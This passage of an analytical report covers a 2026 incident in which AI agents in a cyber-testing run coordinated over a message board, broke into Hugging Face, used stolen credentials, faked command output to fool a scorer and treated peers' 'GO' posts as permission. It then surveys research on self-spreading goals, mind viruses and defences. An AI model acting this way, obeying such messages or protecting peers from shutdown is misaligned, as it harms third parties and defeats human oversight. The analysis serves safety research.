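Some of those other ways were also dishonest. In a separate case, an agent tried to mislead whoever controlled a dataset by requesting access through a stolen Hugging Face account, which it chose because the account looked established and so seemed more likely to win approval. Wijk and colleagues do not say whether this happened before or after the veto, but the two cases suggest that the agents had no general rule against deceiving people.

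By posting what it had found when it asked for consent, the first agent may have told everyone on the board that the sandbox could send email. Another agent could then have emailed the dataset's owner. The investigators report no such email, but none of their twelve searches was specifically for one.

The investigators think the agent that vetoed the email probably took part in the attack. Its handle, 38148C, is the same, apart from the capital letter, as that of the agent that found the Hugging Face credentials and the first way to make the servers disclose files. The investigators don't connect the two, but they found that a handle usually belonged to one agent. If they are the same agent, it refused to let a peer send one email after doing more than almost any other agent to make the Hugging Face break-in possible. It apparently objected to manipulating a person but not to breaking into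 a company's computers.

### Forty seconds to object

Vetoes were one of the conventions agents had developed to manage shared equipment. An agent could post HOLD to ask others to wait, GO to tell them to proceed, or VETO to forbid something. In many cases the agents followed these conventions sensibly. For example, one agent wanted to restore a shared file whose owner had stopped responding. It checked how long a colleague had waited in a similar situation, announced a countdown, and went ahead when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked it.

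Agents sometimes waited before doing something harmful. According to OpenAI, at about 03:00 on 13 July agents had prepared an attack on the package store itself but held off until they got a signal from other agents. They carried out the attack more than five hours later. They waited to coordinate, not for ethical reasons, but the delay shows that agents on the board could get one another to wait.

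In another case, an agent made a proposal that the investigators describe as higher-stakes, and said it would go ahead unless someone vetoed it within about 40 seconds. Nobody replied, and it went ahead. Wijk and colleagues don't say what the proposal was, so we can't tell whether anyone would have wanted to stop it. But the deadline gave other agents almost no chance to consider the proposal and reply. In one exchange that an agent had marked as urgent, the reply took several minutes, judging by the times in the messages.

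The agent with the email credentials asked for permission and got an answer before it acted, but the agent with the 40-second deadline treated silence as consent. An agent can therefore get past a possible veto while keeping to the convention, by setting a deadline that nobody can meet.

Agents also broke the conventions outright. One noticed that many others were violating a hold but decided to keep to it. Another discovered that someone had overwritten its team's code despite its HOLD, and decided to undo the change and post a VETO. Until 13 July, agents also could not be sure who had sent a message, because anyone could post under any name. That morning, after one agent had accidentally impersonated another, agents began to sign messages cryptographically, partly so that others could trust a GO, a HOLD or a VETO. At least 19 agents had published keys by the end of the day. Even then, one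 agent considered verifying a signature but seems to have acted on the message without doing so.

A more serious problem was that agents could mistake a lack of objections for authorisation. One agent had obtained credentials for a cloud service. It reasoned that it was free to see what they gave access to, because there were no holds and nothing on the board prohibited using the credentials outside Hugging Face. But the agents on the board had no authority to permit this, whether or not they objected. When an agent reasons this way, peers who keep their objections to themselves make the action look more acceptable to it.

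Actual approval from other agents could also help to justify harmful behaviour. One agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, and gave the change a harmless-sounding description. An AI agent that reviewed this for the investigators suggested that the behaviour was less concerning than it looked, because other agents on the board had approved it. If the reviewing agent was right about the approval, asking the board first helped to justify this intrusion, although it stopped an email in another case.

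### Warnings that never reached a human

Wijk and colleagues searched all of their roughly 1,300 transcripts for agents that tried to alert humans or thought about doing so. The search returned 10 results, and they estimated that 3 to 6 were real cases. None of the agents in these cases went on to alert anyone.

An AI agent that analysed these cases gave three main reasons:

- Some agents thought that reporting was not their job. One considered reporting exposed credentials and decided that this wasn't its task.
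- Some saw no way to report. The agent that recognised a massive breach asked itself whether it could notify someone, and answered, "No user."
- Some took the matter to the message board instead, and regarded the board as a reasonable authority.

The agents were running unattended, so they had no user to talk to. But the investigators found that agents did not look for a way to report, even when they remarked that they couldn't see one. Meanwhile, agents on the same board had found several routes to the internet and were uploading files to Hugging Face's site. They had also found email credentials, although sending a warning with those would have meant using someone else's account without authorisation. Although OpenAI observes that its models rarely gave up on an ExploitGym task, they did not show the same persistence in reporting what they had seen.

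One agent raised an alarm on the board. It saw a private key in some logs, presumably because of something another agent had done, and called for urgent containment. This is the closest thing in the investigation to an unprompted, voiced objection. The agent may have wanted to protect the key's owner, or to stop a leak that could cause trouble for the agents. Either way, it appealed to other agents, many of which took part in the attack, and not to anyone who could shut the agents down. The investigators do not report what happened next.

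A human might not have acted on a warning either. On 27 June, OpenAI's security monitoring detected suspicious scanning on its research network. Staff traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the package store as a message board, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run. A new alert on 19 July led staff to start shutting down ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later. Humans could stop all the agents at once, which no agent on the board could do, but they first had to recognise that the situation was serious. A direct statement from an agent that its peers were breaking into Hugging Face might have been harder to dismiss than a report of network scanning.

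The agents' written reasoning could also have warned people if anyone had been reading it at the time. OpenAI has since expanded its automated monitoring of this reasoning. A monitor like this can alert humans when an agent privately calls something malicious, even if the agent doesn't decide to report it. OpenAI says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. But this is OpenAI's own judgement about a system it expanded after the incident, when it already knew what to look for.

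### Which objections changed anything?

| Kind of response | What the agent did | Known effect |
|---|---|---|
| Silent exit | Stayed out of the attack | One fewer attacker |
| Self-limitation | Declined to reboot or delete servers, but kept using stolen credentials | No known reboot or deletion by that agent |
| Voiced objection | Called on the board for containment of an exposed key | Not reported |
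| Veto | Told a peer not to email a dataset owner | The peer dropped the email |

Only the veto of the email is known to have changed another agent's behaviour. This doesn't show that vetoes generally work better than other refusals, because the cases also differed in other ways. The email was a minor idea that its own author doubted, whereas most agents on the board were working on the attack by then or soon afterwards. In the recorded cases, no agent tried to veto the attack, so we don't know how the others would have responded.

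Agents did respond to some unsolicited warnings. Warnings after agent 53927's apparent crash made agents much more cautious about tests of that kind. On the evening of 9 July, another agent told its peers to stop an experiment with oversized outputs after the volunteers running it had all gone quiet. A call to stop could therefore spread across the board and have an effect. But these warnings helped agents protect their own runs. An agent that objected to the attack on ethical grounds would have been asking its peers to give up something they thought might help them pass, which they would probably have been less willing to do.

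In OpenAI's account, an agent confirmed on 11 July that a flaw would let it run commands on Hugging Face's servers, but did not run any. Soon afterwards an agent used the same flaw to do so. OpenAI doesn't say whether this was the same agent or why the first attempt stopped short, so the pause may have been preparation and not a refusal. If they were two different agents, the first one's restraint made almost no difference, because it delayed the use of the flaw only briefly.

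Nobody has rerun the incident with more or fewer agents that refuse. OpenAI's later experiments changed the instructions and software around a model instead. The attack continued after one agent stayed out, but we can't infer from that what would have happened if a hundred had stayed out, or if the agent that posted the credentials on 10 July had warned Hugging Face instead.

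## Why do language-model agents take up other agents' requests and examples?

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary that accompanied the company's technical report, lists "agents adopting goals from one another" among four patterns of misbehaviour behind the July attack. Agents may do this because they learned in training that working with other agents is rewarded. They may also treat a peer's message as permission from someone entitled to give it, follow what most of their peers are doing, or favour other AI systems over the humans they work for.

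The July records show most directly that some agents treated a peer's word as permission. Training is a plausible cause of that habit, but the evidence for it comes from a review done afterwards. None of these explanations can be complete, because agents in other settings have fought one another.

### Training that rewards teamwork

OpenAI trains its frontier models to hand work to subagents and exchange information with them through a collaboration tool. In that setting, an agent is nearly always right to do what another agent asks, because both are working on the same job for the same user. Training that rewards the finished job would also reward the subagent for complying. It would not necessarily teach the subagent to check where a request came from, since few requests would come from outsiders.

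OpenAI believes that this training generalised to settings where it had not provided the tool. Its staff reviewed the models' written reasoning from training and found rare cases of agents improvising their own communication channel. Typically, one agent wrote a note in a shared system, either as a reminder to itself or to see how the system worked. Another agent found the note, inferred that other agents were present, and realised that they could use the system to collaborate. In an example OpenAI invented, an agent hides a message in a web address, giving its answer to question 12 of a test and asking for the answer to question 19. According to OpenAI, training then reinforced the habit, which probably made agents in July more likely to think of a message board.

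OpenAI measured unauthorised communication over one of the training runs that contributed to the internal model. The overall rate stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to, rose sharply.

That rise suggests that something in training encouraged the behaviour, but it is not evidence that the official teamwork exercises started it. An agent that finds a missing answer in a note from an unfamiliar agent, and is rewarded for using it, can learn that such notes are worth reading even if it has never used the collaboration tool. OpenAI also found that, during a contributing run, agents increasingly probed off-limits parts of their environment, and an agent that explores more will find more notes.

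OpenAI's evidence is a review of past reasoning, which can't show whether the teamwork exercises caused the behaviour. A better test would be to train two copies of a model, one without the exercises, and give both the same blocked tasks and access to a channel full of other agents' notes. If both copies used the channel equally, the exercises would not be the cause.

There is also some doubt about what OpenAI is claiming. According to Anderson, the company believes that subagent training made its agents defer to other agents. In its written accounts, OpenAI links the training to improvised communication, which is a narrower claim because an agent could trade answers on a message board and still refuse every assignment it found there. Anderson draws on a talk that OpenAI gave on 5 August, and the company may have made a stronger claim there. Wijk and colleagues mention a researcher's suggestion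 that training to collaborate could explain why agents accepted requests from the board, but investigating this was outside their remit.

Anderson thinks the behaviour would be less worrying if it came mostly from subagent training than if agents had learned during general capability training that teaming up is a good way to get rewards. A developer can change a set of teamwork exercises fairly easily, but a strategy that helps with many kinds of task would be harder to remove because ordinary training would keep rewarding it.

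There is better evidence that training can change how a model treats other agents, although it comes from a different company and concerns hostility. Vending Bench Arena is a simulated market in which agents run competing businesses. Anderson reports that Claude, Anthropic's model, lied to other agents, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic blamed training in business tasks and training meant to make Claude resist hostile agents. When it left both out of the training for Claude Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared. Anderson's account doesn't separate their effects, and a new model differs from its predecessor in other ways too. Still, if training can accidentally make a model exploit other agents, it could plausibly make one obey them too.

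### When a peer's "GO" passes for permission

One of the July agents planned to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI reports that the agent first reasoned that it should not do real harm to infrastructure, and that its instructions covered the target program but not Hugging Face. It paused. Another agent then posted GO on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent wrote, "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" and continued.

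This agent had correctly worked out what it was allowed to do and by whom, but it failed to apply that knowledge when the message arrived. A peer cannot widen a task that OpenAI set, so the GO did not authorise the action.

The agent may also have already been inclined to go ahead and used the GO as an excuse. To test this, researchers could replay the case up to the pause and then send the same GO, send the GO with an admission that the sender is only another test agent and can't authorise anything, or send no message. If the agent went ahead just as often without a message, the GO would not have been the cause. If it went ahead after the original GO but not after the sender's admission, it would have been relying on authority the sender did not have.

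This mistake is easier to make because the developer's rules, the user's task and the output of the agent's tools all reach the model as text. Developers train models to give these sources different weight, so that they do not treat a sentence on a web page as an order from the user. The messages on the July board were folder names in a listing that the agent had asked a tool to fetch, so the agent should have treated them only as information. But many read like instructions from a manager, naming the agent that was to do the work, describing the job and specifying where to send the result.

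Other agents wrote about their peers in similar terms. One was considering whether to take down its own target program for the group's research, and a peer told it to go ahead if it accepted "permadeath". The agent noted in its reasoning that it had an explicit yes and that the team was asking for the test, and decided to proceed. KAM1196A, which promised a similar experiment and then tried to delay it, had reasoned at the outset, "We should obey collective." It was deferring to the group, which had even less claim to authority than an orchestrator would.

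Deference could also hold agents back. While JAN183411 was preparing to copy a dataset from Hugging Face, it asked the others to wait. One agent reasoned that it needed to respect the hold, wait for a GO and ask permission. Deference can therefore delay an attack or advance it, depending on who posts and what they want. An agent that stops because a peer told it to has not judged the action for itself, and will probably resume when the peer changes its mind.

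The signatures that agents introduced on 13 July don't solve this problem. A valid signature shows that a message came from the agent that first claimed a name, but not that anyone gave that agent authority. One agent reported that it had acted on "SIGNED" authorisation, as though proof of the sender's identity were enough. To reject the GO, an agent would have needed to ask whether the user or developer had allowed the action, which no peer's signature could establish.

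OpenAI concludes that its agents are "not thoroughly discerning about whom they collaborate with". It is building some training exercises to teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions, and others to teach them to stay within their original task when peers are persuasive. The results could provide some of the missing evidence about why agents follow their peers. If the training makes agents ignore a peer's "GO" instruction but leaves them just as likely to join an attack, then misplaced obedience was only a small part of the problem.

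That is a real possibility, because most agents that joined in the busiest hour mentioned no assignment from a peer. A peer's permission may explain why a particular agent took a step it had hesitated over, but not why most of the agents joined.

### Following what other agents do

An agent may conform because it takes other agents' behaviour as evidence. If hundreds of agents are attacking a server, it may infer that the attack works, or that someone has allowed it. It may also join in simply because the agents around it do, without inferring anything from their behaviour. The first kind of conformity should weaken when the agent has better evidence of its own, but the second might not.

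Some agents joined others' work so readily that it looks like the second kind. Wijk and colleagues found that agents who reached the board after the attack had begun joined it very soon after arriving, and that agents often joined existing lines of work without much thought about whether this would help with their own task. One newcomer marvelled at the size of the swarm and immediately wondered whether to join the agents working on resets. Another decided it urgently needed to join the current team.

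By the time the newcomers arrived, however, the board offered more than an example. It also had working credentials, a tested method and a list of jobs to do. An agent that cared only about its own task might have joined just as quickly, because these made joining easy.

Agents were more selective about one technique for tricking the scorer, faking the recorded output of their own commands. At least three agents seem to have done this on 9 July without many others taking it up. That afternoon another agent posted a version with reusable code, and by the end of the day at least 30 agents had altered their own records. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the earlier versions may not have spread because their inventors had not packaged or advertised them. The reconstructed times could also be wrong, in which case the events may have happened in a different order.

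Two agents had practical reasons for following an example. An agent called DUPB responded to the packaged version by asking whether it could fake a flag. Another, which copied the personal mailbox from a peer, reasoned that a mailbox would be quicker to read than the crowded main listing. Agents did not copy everything available, since only about 7 per cent of those in the investigators' records used the faking technique. The attack on Hugging Face drew far more agents, perhaps because it offered information about the scorer without the same risk of wrecking an agent's own tools.

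A few agents treated others' participation as a reason to stay out. OpenAI quotes one that saw peers gaining control of Hugging Face's servers and wrote, "clearly unethical. We won't." Another described what it saw as multi-agent coordination and infrastructure hacking, and concluded that it should not take part. Wijk and colleagues describe another refusal. OpenAI also reports that some agents took destructive action to stop others transferring private data, but it doesn't say how many, or whether they succeeded. All these agents had the same kind of evidence as the agents that joined, so agents can respond differently to seeing others take part, even when nearly all of them are copies of one model.

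Agreement among copies of a model is weak evidence that an action is acceptable, since they may all have made the same mistake. Copies may also find one another's messages unusually easy to act on. Wijk and colleagues noticed that agents often understood messages that seemed too terse to make sense alone, and they suggest that working on similar tasks with similar models gave the agents a shared context.

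An experiment could separate the effect of the number of peers from the effect of the information they provide. Every agent would get the same description of a working attack and the same credentials. Some would see no sign of other agents, some would see that five had joined, and others that 500 had. If participation rose with the number, conformity would explain the difference. We can't make this comparison from the July records, because the number of attackers and the amount of useful information on the board grew together.

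### Favour towards other AI systems

Agents might also help one another because they value other AI systems. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this in 2026 by giving seven models tasks that would lead to the shutdown of another AI. The models were GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5, GLM 4.7, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. None had instructions or a stated incentive to protect the other AI, and each learned from the context only that it had dealt with that AI before. All seven acted to protect it in some cases, at rates of up to 99 per cent. In one case, a model refused to shut down a Gemini agent and told the user that it had already copied the agent's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to another server.

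These models put another AI's survival ahead of the user's request, but 99 per cent is the highest rate in the study and may depend heavily on the scenario. A model that reads about past dealings with a trusted colleague may continue the story as a loyal colleague would. It may also object to any irreversible deletion. The case that the models favour AI would be stronger if they gave less protection to a valuable database, or to a human colleague's account, under the same conditions.

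Even if the favour is real, protecting a peer differs from adopting its goal. By Castelfranchi's definition, a model adopts the other AI's goal only if it protects that AI because it believes the AI wants to survive. It could instead be protecting the AI for the user's sake, or because it considers the shutdown a mistake. Having the other AI say that it is content to be shut down could help distinguish these motives. If the model still protected it, the model would be acting on a goal of its own.

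Agents that expect to gain from a group have reason to help its members whether or not they care about them. The July agents often seemed pleased to find one another (one wrote, "We've found other agents!"), and several helped peers to their own disadvantage. A preference for other AIs could explain this, but their reasoning frequently mixed generosity with an expected return. One agent, thinking about helping a peer look for bugs, noted that its own task would not benefit, then added that the collective might find a generally useful method if someone freed up time. Two others agreed to keep watch over each other's modified target programs.

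GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts too charitably, but this is a weaker hint that it favours other AI systems, because a model might just as easily adopt the viewpoint of any narrator whose reasoning it reads at length, including a human one.

### Does the tendency belong to one developer?

Nearly all the evidence on training and authority so far concerns OpenAI's models, so the cause could be specific to that company. An incident with Anthropic's Mythos 5 suggests that at least part of the behaviour is more widespread. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, announced that Mythos 5 had attempted a real supply-chain attack during a cybersecurity test. A supply-chain attack hides malicious code in software that other people will install. According to Anderson, the model pressured the volunteer maintainer of an open-source project to accept such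 code.

Instances of Mythos 5 in separate test runs also coordinated through public code repositories, although they were not supposed to work together, and some used GitHub accounts that other agents had created. Agents from two developers thus found unauthorised ways to cooperate while trying to pass cybersecurity tests.

This is good evidence that improvised communication also happens outside OpenAI, but weaker evidence that agents adopt each other's goals. An agent that finds and uses a working account benefits from another agent's work, but it may still be pursuing its original goal. Anderson's account doesn't describe a Mythos 5 instance dropping its own task for a peer's, or treating a peer's message as permission. He considers the incident less serious than the one at OpenAI.

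The incident also doesn't show whether subagent training caused the behaviour. Anderson thinks Anthropic probably trains its models in a similar way, but this is unconfirmed. If it does, either subagent training or a general tendency to use whatever helps could explain both cases. If a model without subagent training also began leaving notes for its peers when it got stuck, that would show that such training isn't necessary for the behaviour.

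The Berkeley study covers more developers. Its seven models come from six companies, three of them Chinese, and all seven protected a peer from shutdown at least sometimes. Something unique to one company's training could not explain that. However, protecting a peer may have little to do with obeying one, so we can't infer from this result how many models would have accepted the GO.

### Agents that fought instead

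Anthropic has also seen agents work against each other's goals instead of adopting them. In an experiment from its *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, which Anderson describes, the company put several Claude agents to work in one codebase with slightly different goals. For example, one agent might have to convert the code to one programming language and another to a different one. The agents often escalated to trying to stop and shut down their rivals, and some sabotaged them with increasingly aggressive malware that copied itself.

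Neither deference to peers nor favouritism towards other AI systems was strong enough to prevent the conflict between these agents. An agent that simply deferred to its peers should have taken up another's choice of language, which would have ended the dispute, and agents that strongly favoured other AI systems should have been reluctant to shut one another down. This doesn't rule out either tendency in OpenAI's models, since the experiment used Claude, which Anthropic has at times trained to resist hostile agents.

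The obvious difference is that the July agents could all succeed. They had separate tasks, and a general way to fool the scorer would have helped them all. In Anthropic's codebase, every file that one agent converted undid or blocked a rival's work, so an agent that took up its rival's goal would have failed at its own.

Agents also came into conflict in July when they needed the same limited resource at the same time. One agent complained on the board that its team's queue was blocked because another agent's programs were flooding a shared Hugging Face repository every few minutes, and that the others had ignored requests to pause. These agents were taking part in the same attack, and most were copies of the same model, but agreeing on the overall objective did not prevent them from obstructing one another.

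| Setting | Could all the agents succeed? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Message board, July 2026 | Yes, if one found a general way to fool the scorer | Agents shared methods and took on one another's projects |
| Shared repository during the attack | Not easily, because one team's output blocked another's | Agents ignored requests to pause |
| Anthropic's codebase | No, because the assigned end results were incompatible | Agents tried to shut down or sabotage one another |
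| Vending Bench Arena | Not equally, because the businesses competed | Claude deceived and threatened rivals |

The agents' chances of finishing their own tasks probably also mattered. Many of the July agents were stuck on impossible tasks or believed they had already failed, so they had little to give up by joining another agent's project. An agent converting a codebase could finish its task if the others stopped interfering, so it had more reason to defend its original goal.

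These settings differ in too many other respects to show which factor matters most, since the models had different training, tasks and tools. A direct test would keep the model fixed and vary whether the agent's own task is possible and whether a peer's goal is compatible with it. The most informative case would be one where the agent can finish its task but a peer asks it to do something incompatible. An agent that prioritises its own task should refuse, so giving way would be strong evidence of misplaced obedience learned in training.

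The conflicts also complicate OpenAI's plan to make its models more distrustful. Anderson warns that training agents to resist exploitation by others may make them more committed to their current goals and so harder for humans to correct. An agent that ignores every outside message would reject a peer's GO, but it might also continue when a human tells it to stop. The training would have to teach agents to recognise who has authority over the task, and to keep accepting correction from those people while refusing orders from peers.

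## How far does a harmful goal spread when it is planted in one agent?

The July records include no comparison group, so they can't show how much one agent's goal changed what the others did. Experimenters can measure this directly by giving one agent a harmful goal, letting it exchange messages with other agents over a fixed network, and counting how many adopt the goal. In these experiments, harmful goals often weaken as agents restate them, and a short warning can stop their spread almost completely. But a goal that comes with an instruction to copy its text word for word can pass through many agents with little loss.

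### What counts as spread

The network determines which agents can read one another's messages. In a complete network every agent can talk to every other, in a line each agent talks only to its neighbours, and in a star all messages go through one central agent. Most experimenters plant the goal in one agent's instructions or in a document it has to read. *Corrupting Ties* (2026) describes a more controlled method, in which the experimenter replaces chosen agents' answers in chosen rounds with a prepared, biased answer. This keeps the planted content the same for every model and network, whereas an agent instructed to be biased might express the bias strongly in one run and weakly in the next. The experimenter does not replace answers in the final round, because that round settles the group's decision and a planted answer could change it without influencing any agent.

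Papers use words such as "infection" for at least three outcomes: an agent passes the message on, accepts its claims, or carries out the harm. An agent that summarises documents might forward a false claim because forwarding text is its job. Another might come to favour rule by AI systems but only write notes about it. A third might run a destructive script without accepting any harmful aim, because it thinks the script is routine maintenance. A high rate of one outcome is therefore weak evidence about the rates of the other two.

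### Early experiments with infectious messages

In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) tested a message that tells each agent reading it to abandon its own task, do part of the attacker's work and pass the message along. They first hid the message in emails, PDFs and web pages that went to the first agent in a pipeline. When later agents saw only part of the message history, an attack without the copying instruction often failed to get past the second agent. The self-copying version got further, though its success rate was about 20 per cent lower than when all the agents shared the full history. With partial histories, a single agent that failed to pass the message on stopped it from spreading further.

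Another experiment simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which talked in random pairs. One agent started with the message. In the town of 10, every agent had it by turn 4.7, and in the town of 50 this took about 11 turns. This spread depended on the attack raising the message's importance score, because each agent recalled only the three memories that scored highest for relevance, recency and importance. Without that manipulation, the number of infected agents soon fell to zero.

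An attack can fail because the model carries it out badly rather than because it refuses, so a weak model can look safe in a test. In Lee and Tiwari's breakdown of failed attacks on the pipelines, GPT-4o had ignored the planted instruction in 66 per cent of cases, but the older GPT-3.5 had done so in only 9 per cent. GPT-3.5 more often garbled the message, made an error or did nothing.

Men, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *A Troublemaker with Contagious Jailbreak Makes Chaos in Honest Towns*, measured whether one attacker could make a town of agents believe a false claim, for example about which restaurant is best. The attacker added optimised text to the claim so that agents would find it easily in memory. After up to 150 rounds of conversation, the agents answered multiple-choice questions about the claim. When every agent was connected to every other, the attack at its peak misled agents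 in 97 per cent of answers in a town of 6, 69 per cent in a town of 20 and 32 per cent in a town of 100. With 20 agents connected in a line or a star, the peak was only about 20 per cent.

The attack weakened because agents put the claim in their own words and dropped the optimised text. By the third retelling, the claim was no easier to retrieve than an irrelevant fact. Its power to mislead agents that retrieved it faded more slowly, and a little remained after six retellings. When Men and colleagues added text that made the model reproduce the whole message, the peak rose to 85 per cent in the town of 100 and to 44 per cent in the line of 20.

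The experiments also varied how many agents knew the correct facts from the start. The table shows the peak percentage of misleading answers among 20 agents, with and without the optimised text.

| Network | 1% know the facts | 50% know the facts | 99% know the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, with attack | 67 | 75 | 66 |
| Complete, comparison | 29 | 20 | 1 |
| Line, with attack | 32 | 19 | 12 |
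| Line, comparison | 23 | 11 | 6 |

Surrounding the attacker with informed agents gave little protection. In the complete network, the attack worked about as well against informed agents as against ignorant ones. In the line network, misleading answers fell from 32 to 12 per cent as more agents knew the facts, but most of that drop also occurred in the comparison runs. Relative to those runs, the attack added 8 or 9 percentage points at the two lower levels of knowledge and 5 at the highest.

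Agents that refuse to pass on a false claim could still do better than agents that only know the right answer. An agent that knows the right answer may still store the false one and repeat it, because it has no instruction to distrust the sender. If the agents were connected in a line, a refusing agent would stop the claim from travelling past it, but in a complete network, where every agent is connected to every other, the attacker could send the claim to the others directly.

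### From messages to a simulated explosion

*Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) counted harmful acts in a simulated chemistry laboratory with seven agents, including a project manager, a literature specialist and a technician that controlled a robot. After the team had started on a legitimate project, the experimenters sent one agent an instruction designed to end in an explosion. The manager had authority over the others, and the technician would probably have acted on the instruction without telling anyone. The experimenters never sent it to either of them, so it had to spread to other agents to cause harm.

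Without any defence, 23 per cent of the runs (42 of 180) ended with an agent ordering the dangerous reaction. Rates for the five OpenAI models ranged from 14 per cent for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo to 50 per cent for GPT-4o mini. A run also ended when the agents stopped sending messages or reached a message limit, so the other runs were not all refusals.

The agents mostly rewrote the instruction as they passed it on. One turned a supposed rush order into a plan for its colleagues, with assurances about safety. Rewriting weakened the optimised text in the towns because that text worked only in its exact form. An instruction in plain language can still work after being rewritten, at least over the few steps it takes to spread through a team of seven.

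### Vaccination and its cost

Peigné and colleagues tried two kinds of defence. The simpler was a safety instruction telling agents to watch for attempts to manipulate them. The other, which they call a *vaccine*, was a false memory, placed at the start of an agent's history, of receiving a malicious request and handling it safely. In one vaccine, a message asks the agent to use the robot to send the laboratory's microscopes to an outside address. The remembered requests were unrelated to explosions.

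Each defence came in a passive version, which had the agent refuse, and an active version, which also had it act against the spread of the request, for instance by messaging colleagues. In the terms used for the July incident, a passive vaccine gives the agent an example of a silent exit, and an active one an example of a voiced objection.

To measure the cost, the experimenters sent agents unusual but harmless requests and counted how many they accepted.

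| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instruction | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instruction | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

According to the paper's abstract, the defences tend to reduce collaboration. In the results, the safety instructions account for that reduction, and the vaccines had no measurable effect on collaboration. Averaged over the models, an active vaccine cut explosions by more than half while agents accepted as many harmless requests as before. It prevented more explosions than the instructions did, but the difference is within the margin of error, so its clear advantage over them is that agents stayed willing to collaborate.

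Results varied widely between models, which the averages do not show. With an active safety instruction, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o caused no explosions, but it accepted only 17 per cent of harmless requests, down from 92 per cent. A passive vaccine also prevented all explosions in this model, without reducing its acceptance of harmless requests. The same vaccine did not help GPT-4o mini, which still caused an explosion in half its runs. GPT-3.5 became less safe when given either safety instruction or the active vaccine.

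Accepting an odd request is also a rough measure of teamwork. It doesn't show whether the laboratory would have finished its project, and in some workplaces an agent ought to question a strange request from a colleague. Peigné and colleagues acknowledge this and note that their attacks were simple. They gave each defence to all seven agents, so their results can't show how many vaccinated agents a team needs.

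### Ideas that carry instructions to spread them

The fullest study so far is *Mind Viruses*, by Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026). They define a *mind virus* as an idea or goal that leads an agent holding it to pass it to others. To develop the ones they planted, they had a language model write many versions, tested how well each spread, and had the model revise the best.

The first setting was a team of six coding agents with a shared workspace and a list of tasks. One agent received a planted idea and could only message the others. Of the four ideas tested, two were benign (concern for whales and concern for the welfare of AI systems) and two were harmful (the supremacy of AI over humans and the dominance of one country). After 30 turns each, the agents learned that they were about to lose their context and could write a last note to their memory file. An agent counted as infected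 only if that file clearly advocated the idea.

The benign ideas spread more easily. The idea of AI supremacy took hold in teams running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5, but not in teams running on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. The spread also depended on which agents could contact each other. When the first agent could contact only one colleague, which then had to persuade the rest, the ideas usually failed at that second step.

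Agents that adopted a harmful idea seldom did much harm. In the Gemini teams that adopted AI supremacy, agents often wrote scripts to keep the message in place or copy it into other files. They went further in only 1 of 20 runs, sending a command that probed the cloud service hosting them. Counting the memory files that held the message would have made the danger look greater than counting the agents' actions. However, these agents had few targets and little time to attack them.

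Agents that stayed out could become targets. Infected Gemini agents commonly discussed converting or "purging" them, and so did agents that had started clean. In one run, an agent called a colleague's silence "formal non-compliance" and told another agent to isolate that colleague and overwrite its messages. An agent that withdraws silently can therefore provoke the others if they notice.

### Passing an idea on while losing its content

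The second setting was a chain of up to ten meetings. In each meeting, two agents exchanged messages and then lost their context, keeping only their files. Newly infected agents then went on to meet clean ones. Each agent could edit its own SOUL.md, a file that set out its character and goals and became part of its instructions every time it started.

Many of the ideas changed as they spread. A message about American dominance became a note that the agents depended on their processor type and operating system. A call for AI rights became a custom of treating the next agent as real. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that agents blended the planted idea with the helpful character already in their files and reworded it into something more acceptable to them. Infection could stay high despite these changes, because an agent counted as infected in this test if its files were likely to pass anything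 forward.

Word-for-word copying prevented much of this drift. It worked especially well for a second group of planted goals, each asking for one specific act: creating a text file that advertised a cryptocurrency, secretly altering a programmer's saved work, deleting a user's files, or running a script from an unknown source. After a small drop at the second meeting, infection rates for these goals stayed roughly level along the chain. But agents with the script goal often inspected the script before running it, so fewer carried out the act exactly as specified.

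When an agent had the goal in SOUL.md, it passed the goal to its partner in 55 per cent of meetings. In 23 per cent, the attempt failed on the sender's side, for example because the sender never raised the subject, and in 22 per cent the partner did not take the goal up. When the goal was in some other file, success fell to 17 per cent. The sender failed to pass the goal on in about half of the failures in the first case and over four-fifths in the second, so those failures involved no refusal by the recipient.

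Agents with other work to do spread the goals less, mainly because their tasks distracted them. Agents without a defined character were more susceptible, and agents that believed they were on a social network were more suspicious. Susceptibility also differed greatly between models, and capability alone didn't explain the differences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune, but GPT-5.4, which had resisted the goal of AI supremacy in the coding team, was about as susceptible to these goals as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

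The most effective defence was a paragraph in SOUL.md warning about patterns of thought that try to spread themselves. It stopped transmission in the chain, and it still worked when the experimenters evolved new messages specifically to beat it. Unlike the safety instructions in the chemistry laboratory, this warning describes the attack's defining feature, which probably helps agents recognise it. Papadopoulos and colleagues don't report how the warning affects ordinary cooperation, which would suffer if agents refused everything containing "tell the others".

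The researchers conclude that mind viruses are a real but currently limited threat. Their attempt to spread one through posts on a local copy of Moltbook, a social network for agents, failed until they combined it with a script that overwrote the reading agent's SOUL.md. They also found no very successful mind virus on the real site. Their comparisons between models need some caution, because they optimised the messages mainly on Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, and messages selected for their effect on one developer's model may work less well on another's. Several of the researchers also have ties to Anthropic, whose models did well, although Haiku was susceptible to the benign ideas and specific acts.

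### Influence that the messages do not mention

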